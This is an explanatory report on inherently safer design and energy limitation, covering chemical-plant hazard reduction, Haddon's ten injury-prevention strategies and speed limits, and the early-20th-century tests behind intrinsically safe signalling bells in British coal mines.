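# Inherently safer design and energy limitation in process and electrical safety

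## Preventing failures and limiting what failures can do

Inherently safer design removes or reduces a hazard, whereas the usual practice is to accept the hazard and surround it with protective equipment. Chemical engineers named the approach in the late 1970s. In a chemical plant, it often means keeping less toxic or flammable material on site. Energy limitation is an older, related approach from electrical engineering, in which the designer keeps a circuit's voltage and current too low for any spark from it to ignite the surrounding gas. It began in British coal mines around the start of the First World War.

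Inherently safer design and energy limitation cap the harm that a failure can do. Most safety work instead lists the ways a system can fail and adds something to prevent or catch each one. A cap on harm also covers failures that nobody listed, as long as its assumptions hold. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, expressed the idea in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, who worked in process safety at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, recounts the lecture in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

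### Hazard and risk

Engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, from risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its consequence. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with two people crossing the ocean, one in a rowboat and one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the same hazard for both, and the consequence of going under is the same. But the rower is far more likely to go under, so the rower runs a great risk and the liner's passenger a small one. The liner is a safeguard, meaning anything that people add to keep a hazard from causing harm.

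Kaplan and Garrick write risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The fraction is not meant for calculation, but it shows that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, though never zero. Inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself, which may be possible to eliminate in particular cases.

For calculation, Kaplan and Garrick define risk more exactly, as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each possible accident becomes a row in a table, with a scenario (s), a probability (p) and a measure of damage (x), and the risk is the whole table. A common shortcut, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives, multiplies probability by consequence to get a single figure. Kaplan and Garrick find that misleading. For example, an accident that kills one person every thousand years and an accident that kills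 a thousand people every million years both come to 0.001 deaths a year, but few people would regard them as the same problem.

### One tank, four kinds of measure

Process safety engineers classify safety measures as inherent, passive, active or procedural. William Haddon's ten strategies for injury prevention are a finer classification. Suppose a plant stores 100 tonnes of flammable solvent in a steel tank, which a pump refills from a pipeline. If the tank splits or overflows, solvent spreads over the ground and gives off vapour, and a spark can set the whole pool alight.

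An inherent measure changes what is in the tank, or how much. A training course from Sandia National Laboratories (2012), a US government laboratory, gives the example of replacing a flammable solvent with water, which leaves nothing to burn. The plant could also keep the solvent but store only one tonne of it. The same course describes how Dow Chemical, after buying a plant in Portugal that made the toxic gas phosgene, cut the largest single stock there from 50 tonnes to one. Engineers usually look for such changes using four principles: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

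A passive measure leaves the 100 tonnes where they are and adds something that works just by being there. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) give pressure vessel designs, dikes and blast walls as examples. A dike is a low wall around the tank that keeps a pool of spilt solvent small without power or moving parts, though the solvent can still burn.

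Active measures have to detect a problem and then respond to it. The obvious one for a tank is a high-level switch that closes the feed valve and stops the pump before the liquid reaches the top. In Sandia's example, the switch trips when the tank is 90% full. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023) describes a review team that found the last alarm on a flammable-liquid tank farm set at 99% of the tank height. If a ten-metre tank fills at a metre an hour, a 90% setting leaves an hour before the liquid reaches the top, compared with six minutes at 99%.

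Procedural measures depend on people. They include a permit system for welding near the tank, operator training and an emergency plan.

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, ranks the four for reliability in the order given here, "usually (but not always)", and adds that real plants need most or all of them together. The ranking largely reflects how much has to work when protection is needed. A water-based solvent protects without anything having to work, while the switch needs a working sensor, a power supply and a valve that closes.

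The Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour exploded, had a version of this problem. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the plant was fully rated for its operating conditions. But the tanks had limited room, while the pipelines feeding them could supply an essentially unlimited amount of fuel, so safety depended on measuring the level and stopping the flow in time.

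### Why nobody can show that a list of failures is complete

Engineers need to know what they are guarding against before they can choose switches, dikes and permits. They often find out through a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or reversed.

Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s US assessment of the risk of nuclear accidents. Critics worried about accidents that the analysts, however careful, had not thought of, because the possible scenarios are infinite and any list of them is finite.

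They concede that this is a valid point about risk analysis, but reply that any alternative to building reactors also has an incomplete list of scenarios, so incompleteness cannot favour one option over another. They also suggest adding a row called "other" to the table, for every scenario not listed elsewhere, and estimating its probability from the available evidence. That evidence includes the fact that no "other" accident has happened yet; if one had, analysts would have listed it.

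That evidence sets only an upper limit on the rate of unlisted accidents. If they occur at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A thousand plant-years without an unlisted accident therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a thousand a year. That record is far too short to show that such accidents are one-in-a-million events. The "other" row also needs a figure for damage, and it is hard to see how to estimate one without a scenario.

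The reply about alternatives also seems weaker than it looks. Every option's list of possible accidents is incomplete, but the unlisted accidents need not be equally bad. A tank holding one tonne of solvent and a tank holding 100 tonnes may both catch fire in unforeseen ways, but the one-tonne fire will be much smaller.

People who run these studies disagree about how much they miss. Primatech (2003), a consultancy, observes that companies staff the teams with people who know the particular plant, so the teams may miss unusual failure mechanisms, and that teams tend to dismiss as not credible any scenario they have not experienced. The Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, claims that well-run studies find nearly all major accident scenarios. It blames most misses on clients who decline to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and says that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen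 during such non-routine periods. These claims deserve some discount because the firm sells such studies. Garrick's own position, decades later, is between the two. *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018) calls incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, but says that analysts know how to do more complete studies and that regulations do not require them.

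More effort would probably close much of the gap, but it could not prove the gap closed, because the only way to check a list for missing entries is to think of them.

### What a consequence bound needs

A consequence bound is a limit on how much harm any failure can cause, as long as the bound's stated assumptions hold. In the table, it is a number X that no entry in the damage column can exceed, including the entry for "other". The bound holds even if the rest of the table is blank.

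The US chemical accident rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, take a similar approach. An owner must calculate a worst-case release, meaning the largest quantity that could escape from the failure of a vessel or pipe and carry harmful effects the greatest distance. The calculation starts from that quantity, regardless of what caused the failure. If the harmful distance falls short of the nearest place the public might be, the process can qualify for the lightest requirements, provided it has had no accident with serious offsite effects in five years and the owner has coordinated with local emergency services.

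In an exercise from Sandia's course, one party wants a single large tank and another wants two small ones, arguing that the worst case would then be half as serious. The argument holds as long as only one tank fails at a time, but a fire or earthquake could open both.

A passive measure can also set a bound. Hendershot describes a reaction that can generate at most 120 pounds per square inch if it runs out of control, in a vessel built for 200. The vessel contains the runaway reaction whatever its cause, provided that the chemists' figure of 120 is correct and the vessel is still as strong as it was when new.

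Limiting what a failure can do requires knowing how the hazard causes harm and the threshold below which that harm is tolerable, rather than having a list of possible failures. Both are known fairly well for household hot water. Hendershot cites advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to keep it no hotter than 125°F (about 52°C), at a time when burns from household water sent 300 young children to emergency rooms every day. The limit protects a child no matter who turned on the tap or why. It still depends on exposure being short, since water at 52°C will burn skin that stays in it for several minutes.

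Refrigerants show that limiting known hazards can leave unknown ones in place. Hendershot recounts that early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced them from the 1930s and removed those hazards, but turned out to damage the environment by destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Even a strict limit on toxicity and flammability would not have prevented this damage, because nobody yet knew that refrigerants could cause harm in this way.

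### Energy in a circuit and gas in air

Voltage, in volts, drives electric charge around a circuit. Current, in amperes, is the rate at which the charge flows, and resistance, in ohms, is the opposition it meets. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, or I = V/R. A 12-volt supply with a 120-ohm resistor built into its output can therefore deliver no more than 0.1 amperes, even if someone lays a spanner across the terminals. The most power it can feed into anything outside is V²/4R, or 0.3 watts. These limits are a simple example of a consequence bound. They hold for every fault beyond the resistor, but not if the resistor itself fails in a way that lets more current through.

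Some components save up energy and release it all at once, which a limit on the supply does not prevent. A coil stores energy in its magnetic field, in the amount

E = ½LI²

where L is the coil's inductance in henries. The current in a coil cannot stop instantly. If a wire breaks, the voltage across the gap climbs until the current jumps it as a spark, and the stored energy goes into the spark. A capacitor, which is two conductors with an insulator between them, stores

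E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance in farads, and it can discharge when two contacts touch. A coil of 0.1 henries carrying 0.1 amperes holds 0.5 millijoules. A capacitor of 10 microfarads at 12 volts holds 0.72. These are tiny amounts, but a fraction of a millijoule is enough to ignite some mixtures of gas and air. Because of the squares, halving the current or the voltage cuts the stored energy to a quarter.

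A gas burns in air only within a certain range of concentrations, its flammable range. Below this range there is too little fuel for a flame to spread, and above it there is too little oxygen. At ordinary temperature and pressure, the range is about 5 to 15% by volume for methane and 4 to 75% for hydrogen. Staying above the upper limit gives poor protection in practice, because a cloud that is too rich to burn passes through the flammable range as it mixes with more air.

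The lower limit is more useful, and explains how a flammable refrigerant can be acceptable in a kitchen. Hendershot mentions home refrigerators that use as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which needs a concentration of roughly 43 grams per cubic metre of air to burn. If all 120 grams leaked and mixed evenly through a kitchen of 30 cubic metres, the concentration would be 4 grams per cubic metre, less than a tenth of that limit. This result doesn't depend on the cause of the leak, but it does depend on even mixing. Isobutane is heavier than air, and if it collected along the floor or inside the cabinet, the same 120 grams could make nearly three cubic metres of flammable mixture.

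### "Inherently safer" and "intrinsically safe"

According to Sandia's course, a technology can be called "inherently safer" only in comparison with another, for named hazards, in a given place and for a given population. An inherently safer design does not necessarily have a lower overall risk. Supplying a gas from many small cylinders instead of one large one makes the worst leak smaller, but workers then connect and disconnect cylinders more often, and each time could cause a leak. Students in the course also compare crossing a country by land and by airliner. The airliner's hazards are far greater because it flies at 970 kilometres an hour, ten kilometres up, with tanks full of fuel, but per kilometre it is less likely than a car to kill a traveller.

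Certifiers call a particular circuit "intrinsically safe" when its sparks and hot surfaces cannot ignite a stated class of gas, even with the faults that the standard specifies. The certification covers only ignition and does not compare the circuit with other designs. Kletz at first called his approach "intrinsically safer". According to CEP, the name later became "inherently safer" to avoid confusion with the electrical term.

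## Haddon's ten strategies and speed limits on roads

A speed limit limits energy, because a moving car does harm through its kinetic energy, which depends on mass and speed. The theory behind this comes from injury research in the early 1960s. William Haddon, a public health physician who became the first head of the US government's highway safety agency, recounts its origins in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980).

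### Injury as energy

In 1949, John Gordon suggested that injuries behave like infectious diseases, with seasons and local outbreaks. He compared the germ to objects such as a loose floorboard. Haddon thought this comparison was wrong, because nobody gets malaria without the malaria parasite, but people often break bones without loose floorboards. The counterpart of the parasite would have to be present in every injury of a given kind.

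James Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell University, wrote in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." The energy can be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon came to much the same view independently about three months later. He added that water, carbon monoxide and cyanide injure by interfering with the body's own use of energy, and that frostbite comes from a lack of heat.

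If an injury needs energy, limiting the energy limits the injury, however the accident began. But the body can absorb a great deal of energy if it arrives slowly enough or over a large enough area. Haddon's example is the astronaut, who absorbs and gives back huge amounts of mechanical energy without harm. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, by Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues, describes how Hugh De Haven, whose work Haddon built on, studied people who fell 50 to 150 feet and escaped serious injury. Without air resistance, they would have landed at 62 to 108 km/h.

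Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite John Stapp, who strapped himself in and slowed from 632 mph to rest in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. His average deceleration was about 20 times the acceleration of gravity (20 g). A car crash at a much lower speed can cause a much higher deceleration if the occupant stops over a short distance. Stopping from speed v over a distance d takes an average deceleration of v²/2d. At 50 km/h, a belted occupant who stops over 60 centimetres as the car crumples undergoes about 16 g, while an unbelted occupant's head that stops against a hard dashboard in 3 centimetres undergoes about 330 g.

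Injury therefore requires energy, but the amount of energy alone does not determine how severe the injury will be. Setting an energy limit also requires an assumption about how the energy reaches the body.

### The ten strategies

Haddon turned the theory into a list of ten ways to reduce damage. He published it in *On the Escape of Tigers* in 1970 and again in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* in 1973. By 1980, he had extended the list from energy to every environmental hazard, including germs and poisons. The table follows the 1980 version. Haddon did not sort the strategies by whether they cap the harm, so the last column is this report's judgement, and it applies only to the road example.

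| Strategy | Road example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | Not making a dangerous type of vehicle | Caps harm: that vehicle can hurt nobody |
| 2. Create less of it | Lower vehicle speeds | Caps harm, if vehicles keep to the speed |
| 3. Prevent its release | A parking brake on a hill | Makes a crash less likely |
| 4. Change the rate or place of release | Brakes | Makes a crash less likely, and often slower |
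| 5. Separate people from it in space or time | Pavements and pedestrian signals | Makes a crash less likely |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | A guardrail | Caps harm, up to the impact it can withstand |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away | Caps harm from hitting the pole |
| 8. Make people more resistant | Treating osteoporosis | Reduces harm without capping it |
| 9. Start countering the damage | Fast rescue and emergency care | Reduces harm without capping it |
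| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Surgery and physiotherapy | Reduces harm without capping it |

Comparing brakes with a guardrail shows why the last column matters. Brakes don't help a driver who has fallen asleep, but a guardrail works even if the driver is asleep, drunk or suicidal, a tyre bursts, or the road is icy. Its limit is mechanical, since a heavy lorry may go through a rail that would stop a car.

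Baker and Haddon conclude from this that the most important cause of a problem may not be the best place to attack it. Studies they cite found that between half and three-quarters of drivers apparently responsible for the crashes that killed them had been drinking. Even so, airbags and better roadsides should get funding before campaigns against drinking if they save more lives for the same cost.

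Haddon also ranked "passive" measures, which require no action from the person at risk, above "active" ones, which require it. Process engineers use these words differently. An airbag is passive in Haddon's sense because the driver does nothing, but a process engineer would call it active because it has to detect a crash and respond.

Sleet and colleagues report an estimate that US vehicle safety standards, which they trace to Haddon's approach, saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. Those standards also cover brakes and lights, so the estimate does not measure the effect of limiting harm by itself.

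### What a lower speed changes

The kinetic energy of a car of mass m moving at speed v is

E = ½mv²

A 1,500 kg car has about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 50 km/h and 52 at 30 km/h, so cutting the speed by 40% removes 64% of the energy.

A pedestrian absorbs only a small part of this, because the car barely slows down. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg person and carries them along with it, momentum is conserved and the collision dissipates about 6.9 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 2.5 at 30 km/h, the same proportion as before. Doubling the car's mass raises the energy dissipated at 50 km/h only to about 7.1 kilojoules, so a speed limit protects pedestrians far more than a weight limit does. Weight matters more when two cars collide, because the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed.

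Lower speed also prevents some crashes. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 13.3 metres. From 50 km/h, it covers 13.9 metres before the brakes come on. If a child steps out 13.5 metres ahead, the slower driver stops just short and the faster driver hits the child at 50 km/h.

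### How fast is tolerable

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term aim is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth proposed speeds to match that aim in a 1999 paper. They allowed 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other side-on at junctions, 70 km/h where they can meet head-on, and 100 km/h or more where neither kind of crash between cars is possible.

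Each of these speeds depends on the worst kind of crash that the road allows. A barrier between opposing lanes prevents head-on crashes, so it can justify a higher limit.

Setting such speeds depends on how fast an impact people can survive, and estimates differ. Lubbe and colleagues (2022) analysed German crashes from 1999 to 2020 and found that a pedestrian's risk of death reaches 10% at an impact speed of 56 km/h. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), which used US crashes from 1994 to 1998, put the 10% risk at a little under 40 km/h. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 56 km/h as at 40 km/h.

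Part of the gap may come from the vehicles. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) analyzed 202 US pedestrian crashes and accounted for the height of the vehicle's front end. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* that the risk of serious injury is higher for a typical US pickup than for a typical car, and also rises faster with speed. The exact shape of the curves is uncertain because the sample is small. A review of 682,509 collisions by Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found, according to Autocar, that an adult pedestrian is 44% more likely to die if hit by an SUV or light truck than by an ordinary car, and a child under ten is 130% more likely to die.

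A 30 km/h limit is less cautious than it looks on the German estimate, because Vision Zero also aims to prevent serious injuries, which happen at lower speeds than deaths, and because older people are more fragile than the average person in any of these curves. None of the curves has a sharp threshold below which everyone survives, so the limit is a weaker bound than the pressure rating on a vessel that can contain any runaway reaction. It holds the risk of death to a level a government has decided to accept for the vehicles and people in the data, and it permits more harm if carmakers later sell taller vehicles.

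### Speed limits and speed limiters

A posted speed limit caps a vehicle's kinetic energy only if the driver obeys it. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit on most built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph (32 km/h). Slowing from 30 to 20 mph cuts a vehicle's kinetic energy by 56%, but average speeds fell by only a few miles an hour. Slowing from 28 to 25 mph, for example, cuts kinetic energy by about 20%.

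Police nevertheless recorded roughly a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads in the first year than in the year before. Analysts have to count the two kinds of road together because the law moved many roads from one group to the other. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the new limit caused. Casualties may already have been falling, traffic and weather vary from year to year, and some drivers may have switched to other routes. Still, a fall of this size would be surprising if the limit had done nothing.

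The alternative is to build the limit into the vehicle. Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005), in *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, give the example of warehouses, where a company can limit forklift speed with either a rule or a device that caps the truck's top speed. They point out that Haddon's list does not account for whether workers follow the rule. Compliance matters much less with the device, although somebody could still tamper with it.

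Early efforts to increase seat belt use show that the type of device matters. Baker and Haddon describe a professionally made television campaign that did not increase belt use at all. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. Starter locks stopped 1974 cars from starting until front-seat occupants had gone through a set sequence with their belts. In early results, about half of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the locks. Almost half still found a way to go unbelted despite the lock.

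Current speed devices range from reminders to hard limits. European Union rules require new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to determine the local speed limit and warns the driver or pushes back on the accelerator. The driver can override it or switch it off, so it is closer to the 1972 buzzer than to a cap. Heavy lorries in the EU carry a stricter device that holds them to 90 km/h under engine power. This caps their speed on a motorway but doesn't help on a street where the safe speed is 30 km/h. A limiter that enforced 30 km/h there would depend on sensors and maps to determine its location, which the lorry's fixed limit does not need.

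### The decisions behind a crash

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, instead treats accidents as failures of control over a whole system, which includes managers, regulators and commercial pressures as well as machines. From this point of view, the energy model explains why a pedestrian's leg broke but not the decisions that made the accident possible, such as a council keeping a 50 km/h limit outside a school or a carmaker making its bonnets higher.

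Haddon partly answered this. He wrote that his list is an aid for finding measures, not a formula for choosing policy, and that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact causes. Purifying water protects a town even if nobody knows which germs are in it. Likewise, engineers do not need to understand council politics to know that a speed of 30 km/h outside the school would make the worst crash there less severe. Haddon also recognized the role of institutions. He complained that US carmakers had resisted automatic crash protection for more than a decade by insisting that safety was the driver's responsibility.

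This reply seems right about how to choose a limit, but weaker on how to keep one in place. The starter lock had doubled belt use, but drivers hated it, and within about a year of its introduction Congress barred regulators from requiring it. The energy model would not have predicted that. The system-safety approach at least directs attention to who can remove a limit and why they might want to.

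The same problem affects the assumptions behind a speed limit. Someone has to check a limit based on older cars against current ones. PIARC, the World Road Association, notes that the department that sets speed limits may not be the one that runs the roads, and in most countries neither has any say over the height of a pickup's front end.

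## Signalling bells in coal mines, 1912 to 1916

Before the First World War, British law limited battery signalling circuits in coal mines to 25 volts. This was meant to keep any spark too weak to ignite gas, but voltage was the wrong quantity to limit. Tests after an explosion at Senghenydd in South Wales showed that one common bell could ignite gas at less than a fifth of the legal voltage, while a few others were safe at the full 25 volts. Intrinsic safety began with the work that explained this difference.

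### The bells at Senghenydd

Engines hauled trains of coal trams along the underground roads at Senghenydd's Universal Colliery, and men along the roads needed to signal the engine house. The Colliery Guardian (1914), a trade weekly, describes the system. Two bare galvanised steel wires ran along the side of the road, 12 to 18 inches apart, to an electric bell and a battery of six to nine dry cells. Each cell gave about 1.5 volts when new, so the battery gave about 9 to 13.5 volts. A man could ring the bell from any point on the road by pressing the wires together or laying a knife or file across them.

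The bell was a trembler. Current flowing through a coil magnetises an iron core, which attracts a small iron arm. The arm strikes the gong and pulls apart a pair of contacts, cutting off the current. A spring then returns the arm, the contacts close, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Each break releases the coil's stored energy as a spark, either inside the bell or on the open road, when a man takes his knife off the wires while the bell's contacts are closed. The bells at Senghenydd had iron covers that were not gas-tight, and the wires had no protection.

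The mine gave off about 1,200 cubic feet of inflammable gas a minute. This gas, which miners call firedamp, is mostly methane. A roof fall could release much more. Gas from one fall in October 1910 kept coming for four days after miners had cleared the debris.

### The explosion and the inquiry

Shortly after eight on the morning of 14 October 1913, an explosion swept through the west side of the mine. It killed 439 men and boys, and falling stone killed a rescuer soon afterwards. The Northern Mine Research Society's *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire* calls the explosion the worst in the history of British mining.

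Richard Redmayne, the Chief Inspector of Mines, led the official inquiry into the Senghenydd disaster. According to The Colliery Guardian (1914), he found a "strong probability" that the explosion began on a haulage road called the Mafeking incline, after heavy falls of roof had released gas. He saw only two apparent means of ignition there, electric sparks from the signalling apparatus and sparks from falling rock, and he did not choose between them.

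An inspector named Atkinson told the inquiry that he favoured an electric spark as the cause of the Senghenydd explosion, as the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Senghenydd Inquiry* (1914) reported. In a separate report printed in The Colliery Guardian (1914), Evan Williams, a coal owner who sat with Redmayne as an assessor, instead blamed an open lamp 440 yards from the pit bottom. He argued that the signalling circuit could not have made a spark strong enough to ignite gas, and that nobody was signalling at the time.

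The evidence was stronger for an earlier explosion at Bedwas, another Welsh colliery, on 27 March 1912. Redmayne considered it proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that sparks from an electric bell had caused it. Atkinson warned mine owners throughout South Wales about Bedwas in a circular that August, and Redmayne was astonished that the managers at Senghenydd had still taken the risk.

The regulations required owners to prevent "open sparking" where gas was likely. Counsel for the owners argued that a spark too weak to ignite gas did not count as open sparking. This is the central idea of intrinsic safety. W. M. Thornton, professor of electrical engineering at Armstrong College in Newcastle, supported it in evidence, saying that quite large flashes could fail to ignite the most inflammable mixture and that "the eye was no guide", according to The Colliery Guardian (1914). But the owners also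 had to show that their sparks were weak enough, and the available tests were poor.

### From nine cells to three

In January 1914 Robert Nelson, the government's electrical inspector of mines, ran tests at a rescue station in New Tredegar. He connected a bell from Senghenydd to two signal wires in an explosive mixture and rubbed a knife edge along them. The gas ignited with nine cells, at 13.5 volts, but not at any lower voltage. The colliery's electricians said they had never measured more than 9 volts on their batteries, which seemed to leave a margin of 4.5 volts.

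Nelson thought the margin "altogether inadequate". He had seen only two ignitions in 20 minutes at 13.5 volts, and he expected longer tests to produce ignitions at lower voltages. A fault in the bell could also let more current through.

R. V. Wheeler, a Home Office chemist at the experimental station at Eskmeals in Cumberland, soon proved him right. The Colliery Guardian (1914) printed his results. Wheeler put the signal contacts in a box of methane and air and connected them to a Senghenydd bell and a battery outside. With 8 to 9.5% methane, the range that ignites most easily, three dry cells were enough to ignite the gas. They gave 4.5 volts and drove 0.45 amperes through the bell's 10 ohms. It took five cells to ignite the gas at the bell's own contacts, so the bare wires were the greater danger.

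When Wheeler worked the contacts by hand at the limiting voltage, the gas ignited only after he had closed them some 30 or 40 times. The strength of the flash depended on how quickly the contacts separated and on whether the bell's own contacts were closed at that instant. A motor-driven device that made and broke the circuit regularly ignited the gas at the first or second break.

This largely explains the result at New Tredegar. If each contact by hand has about one chance in 35 of igniting the gas, someone who makes 20 contacts will see no ignition more than half the time. A short test by hand can therefore make a dangerous circuit appear safe.

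Wheeler's figures do not show that a signal caused the Senghenydd disaster. His cells had little internal resistance. Worn cells deliver less current, and each mile of signal wire adds about 13 ohms. Williams put the working voltage of the colliery's old batteries below 6 volts. But even 5 volts across a 10-ohm bell would drive 0.5 amperes, so Williams's view that the evidence against an electrical cause was "quite conclusive" seems much too confident.

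### Why a lower voltage limit would not have worked

Wheeler also added plain resistance to the circuit, as a long run of wire would. Ignition took three cells with the bell alone and 15 cells, or 22.5 volts, with another 50 ohms. The voltage needed rose fivefold, but the igniting current stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 amperes. Voltage mattered mainly because it helped to set the current. Wheeler concluded that there would be little risk below 25 volts if the current stayed under 0.30 amperes.

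A voltage limit caps the current only if the resistance of the circuit is known. Wheeler and Thornton tested 17 bells for a Home Office report, which The Colliery Guardian printed as *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916), and found resistances from 9 to about 120 ohms. The 9-ohm bell ignited gas at 0.22 amperes. A 25-volt battery of wet Leclanché cells, the type that most mines used, could drive 0.75 amperes through it, and a 15-volt battery of the same cells could drive 0.60 amperes, nearly three times the igniting current. The current falls less than the voltage because each wet cell has substantial internal resistance, so removing cells also lowers the resistance of the circuit.

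Some bells were unsafe even at 3 or 4 volts. A lower legal limit would also have made signalling less reliable. Bells powered by dry cells could on average tolerate another 200 ohms of wire and bad connections at 25 volts before they stopped ringing, but only about 120 ohms at 15 volts. Wheeler and Thornton therefore advised against lowering the limit. They preferred to change the bells and suggested making wet cells compulsory.

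In a paper published in January 1916, another engineer called 25 volts "much too high" and proposed six. According to The Colliery Guardian (1916), he thought a voltage limit was not enough and that the law should also require sparks to be too weak to ignite a specified mixture of methane and air. This second condition applies to the spark itself, whatever combination of battery, wire and bell produces it.

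### Inductance and the speed of the break

The igniting current also depended on the coil. Wheeler compared the Senghenydd bell with one that Thornton had lent him. Both had a resistance of 10 ohms, but the Senghenydd bell had an inductance of 0.344 henries and Thornton's had 0.135. The Senghenydd bell ignited gas at 0.45 amperes and Thornton's at 0.70. The formula for stored energy, ½LI², gives 35 millijoules for the Senghenydd bell and 33 for Thornton's.

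Thornton (1914), in *The Limiting Conditions for the Safe Use of Electricity in Coal Mining*, held that the energy needed for ignition was the same at every inductance from 0.02 to 0.6 henries. Stored energy therefore looked like the quantity to limit.

The joint experiments with Wheeler two years later did not fit this. The experimenters wound the magnet of one bell with different numbers of turns to vary its inductance, used a machine to break the circuit quickly at 25 volts, and recorded the smallest current that ignited the gas. The Colliery Guardian (1916) printed ten pairs of values, and the table gives six of them. The last column shows ½LI² calculated from these figures.

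| Inductance L (henries) | Igniting current I (amperes) | L × I | Stored energy (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 91 |
| 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 48 |
| 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1.27 | 0.145 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 8 |

L × I stays close to 0.18 from 0.70 henries upwards but is about 20% higher in the first two rows, so the rule is approximate. The stored energy at ignition varies much more, falling by a factor of eleven from 91 millijoules to 8.

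When the circuit opens, the coil generates a voltage equal to its inductance (L) multiplied by the rate at which the current falls. Thornton (1915), in *A New Battery Signalling Bell*, found that this voltage peaked at about ten times the battery's voltage in good bells and lasted about a thousandth of a second. If the contacts always separate at the same speed, the current falls at a rate proportional to its starting value (I), so the voltage is proportional to L × I. Wheeler and Thornton concluded that a fast break ignites gas when this voltage is high enough.

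In the tests, ignition depended on the stored energy when the circuit was broken slowly. At speeds between slow and fast breaks, neither this rule nor the one for fast breaks held. Results from earlier tests at 90 volts, on coils of 0.008 to 0.09 henries, had fitted a constant value of L × I^1.4, where L is the inductance and I is the current.

A limit on stored energy alone could have been dangerous. A limit of 30 millijoules, a little below the igniting energy of Wheeler's first two bells, would have allowed 0.17 amperes in a 2-henry coil, which ignited gas at 0.09 amperes. In practice, Wheeler and Thornton had to limit the current in a coil of known inductance, and to test it with the kind of break most likely to ignite gas, although people often describe intrinsic safety as limiting energy. Modern standards likewise rely on measured curves of igniting current.

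### Bells that could not ignite gas

Wheeler and Thornton proposed limiting the strength of the battery and giving the bell enough resistance that the strongest permitted battery could not deliver the igniting current, even if somebody connected the signal wires directly. One way to add resistance was to wind the bell's magnet with brass wire. Brass has about six times the resistivity of copper, so a brass winding can have a high resistance with relatively few turns, and therefore without a very large inductance.

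Another method reduces the flash instead of the current. The maker adds a second winding around the same core and joins its ends. When the circuit breaks, the collapsing magnetic field drives a current around this closed winding. That current slows the collapse, so the voltage across the gap is lower and less of the energy goes into the flash. A copper sleeve around the core works the same way.

The table compares three modified bells with the ordinary 9-ohm bell. A bell is safe with a given battery if the maximum current the battery can drive through it is less than the igniting current.

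| Bell | Most current from 25 V of dry cells (amperes) | Most current from 25 V of wet cells (amperes) | Igniting current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9 ohms | 1.80 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Short-circuited second winding, 25 ohms | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.14 (at 41 V) |
| Copper sleeve, 107 ohms | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.35 (at 41 V) |
| Brass winding, 120 ohms | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 (at 22 V) |

The bells with a second winding and a copper sleeve were safe with either battery. The brass-wound bell was safe only with wet cells, with a margin of about 6%. Dry cells of the same voltage could make it ignite gas, because its safety depended on the battery's internal resistance.

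A safe bell also had to be audible. Wheeler and Thornton measured loudness by moving the test bell until listeners at a fixed point judged it as loud as a standard bell. More turns of wire raised the inductance, which lowered the igniting current, but they also let the bell ring on less current. A bell's loudness at its igniting current, divided by that current, rose from 0.39 with four layers of wire to 8.72 with 28, then fell with more layers. Wheeler and Thornton recommended 25 to 30 layers of fine wire.

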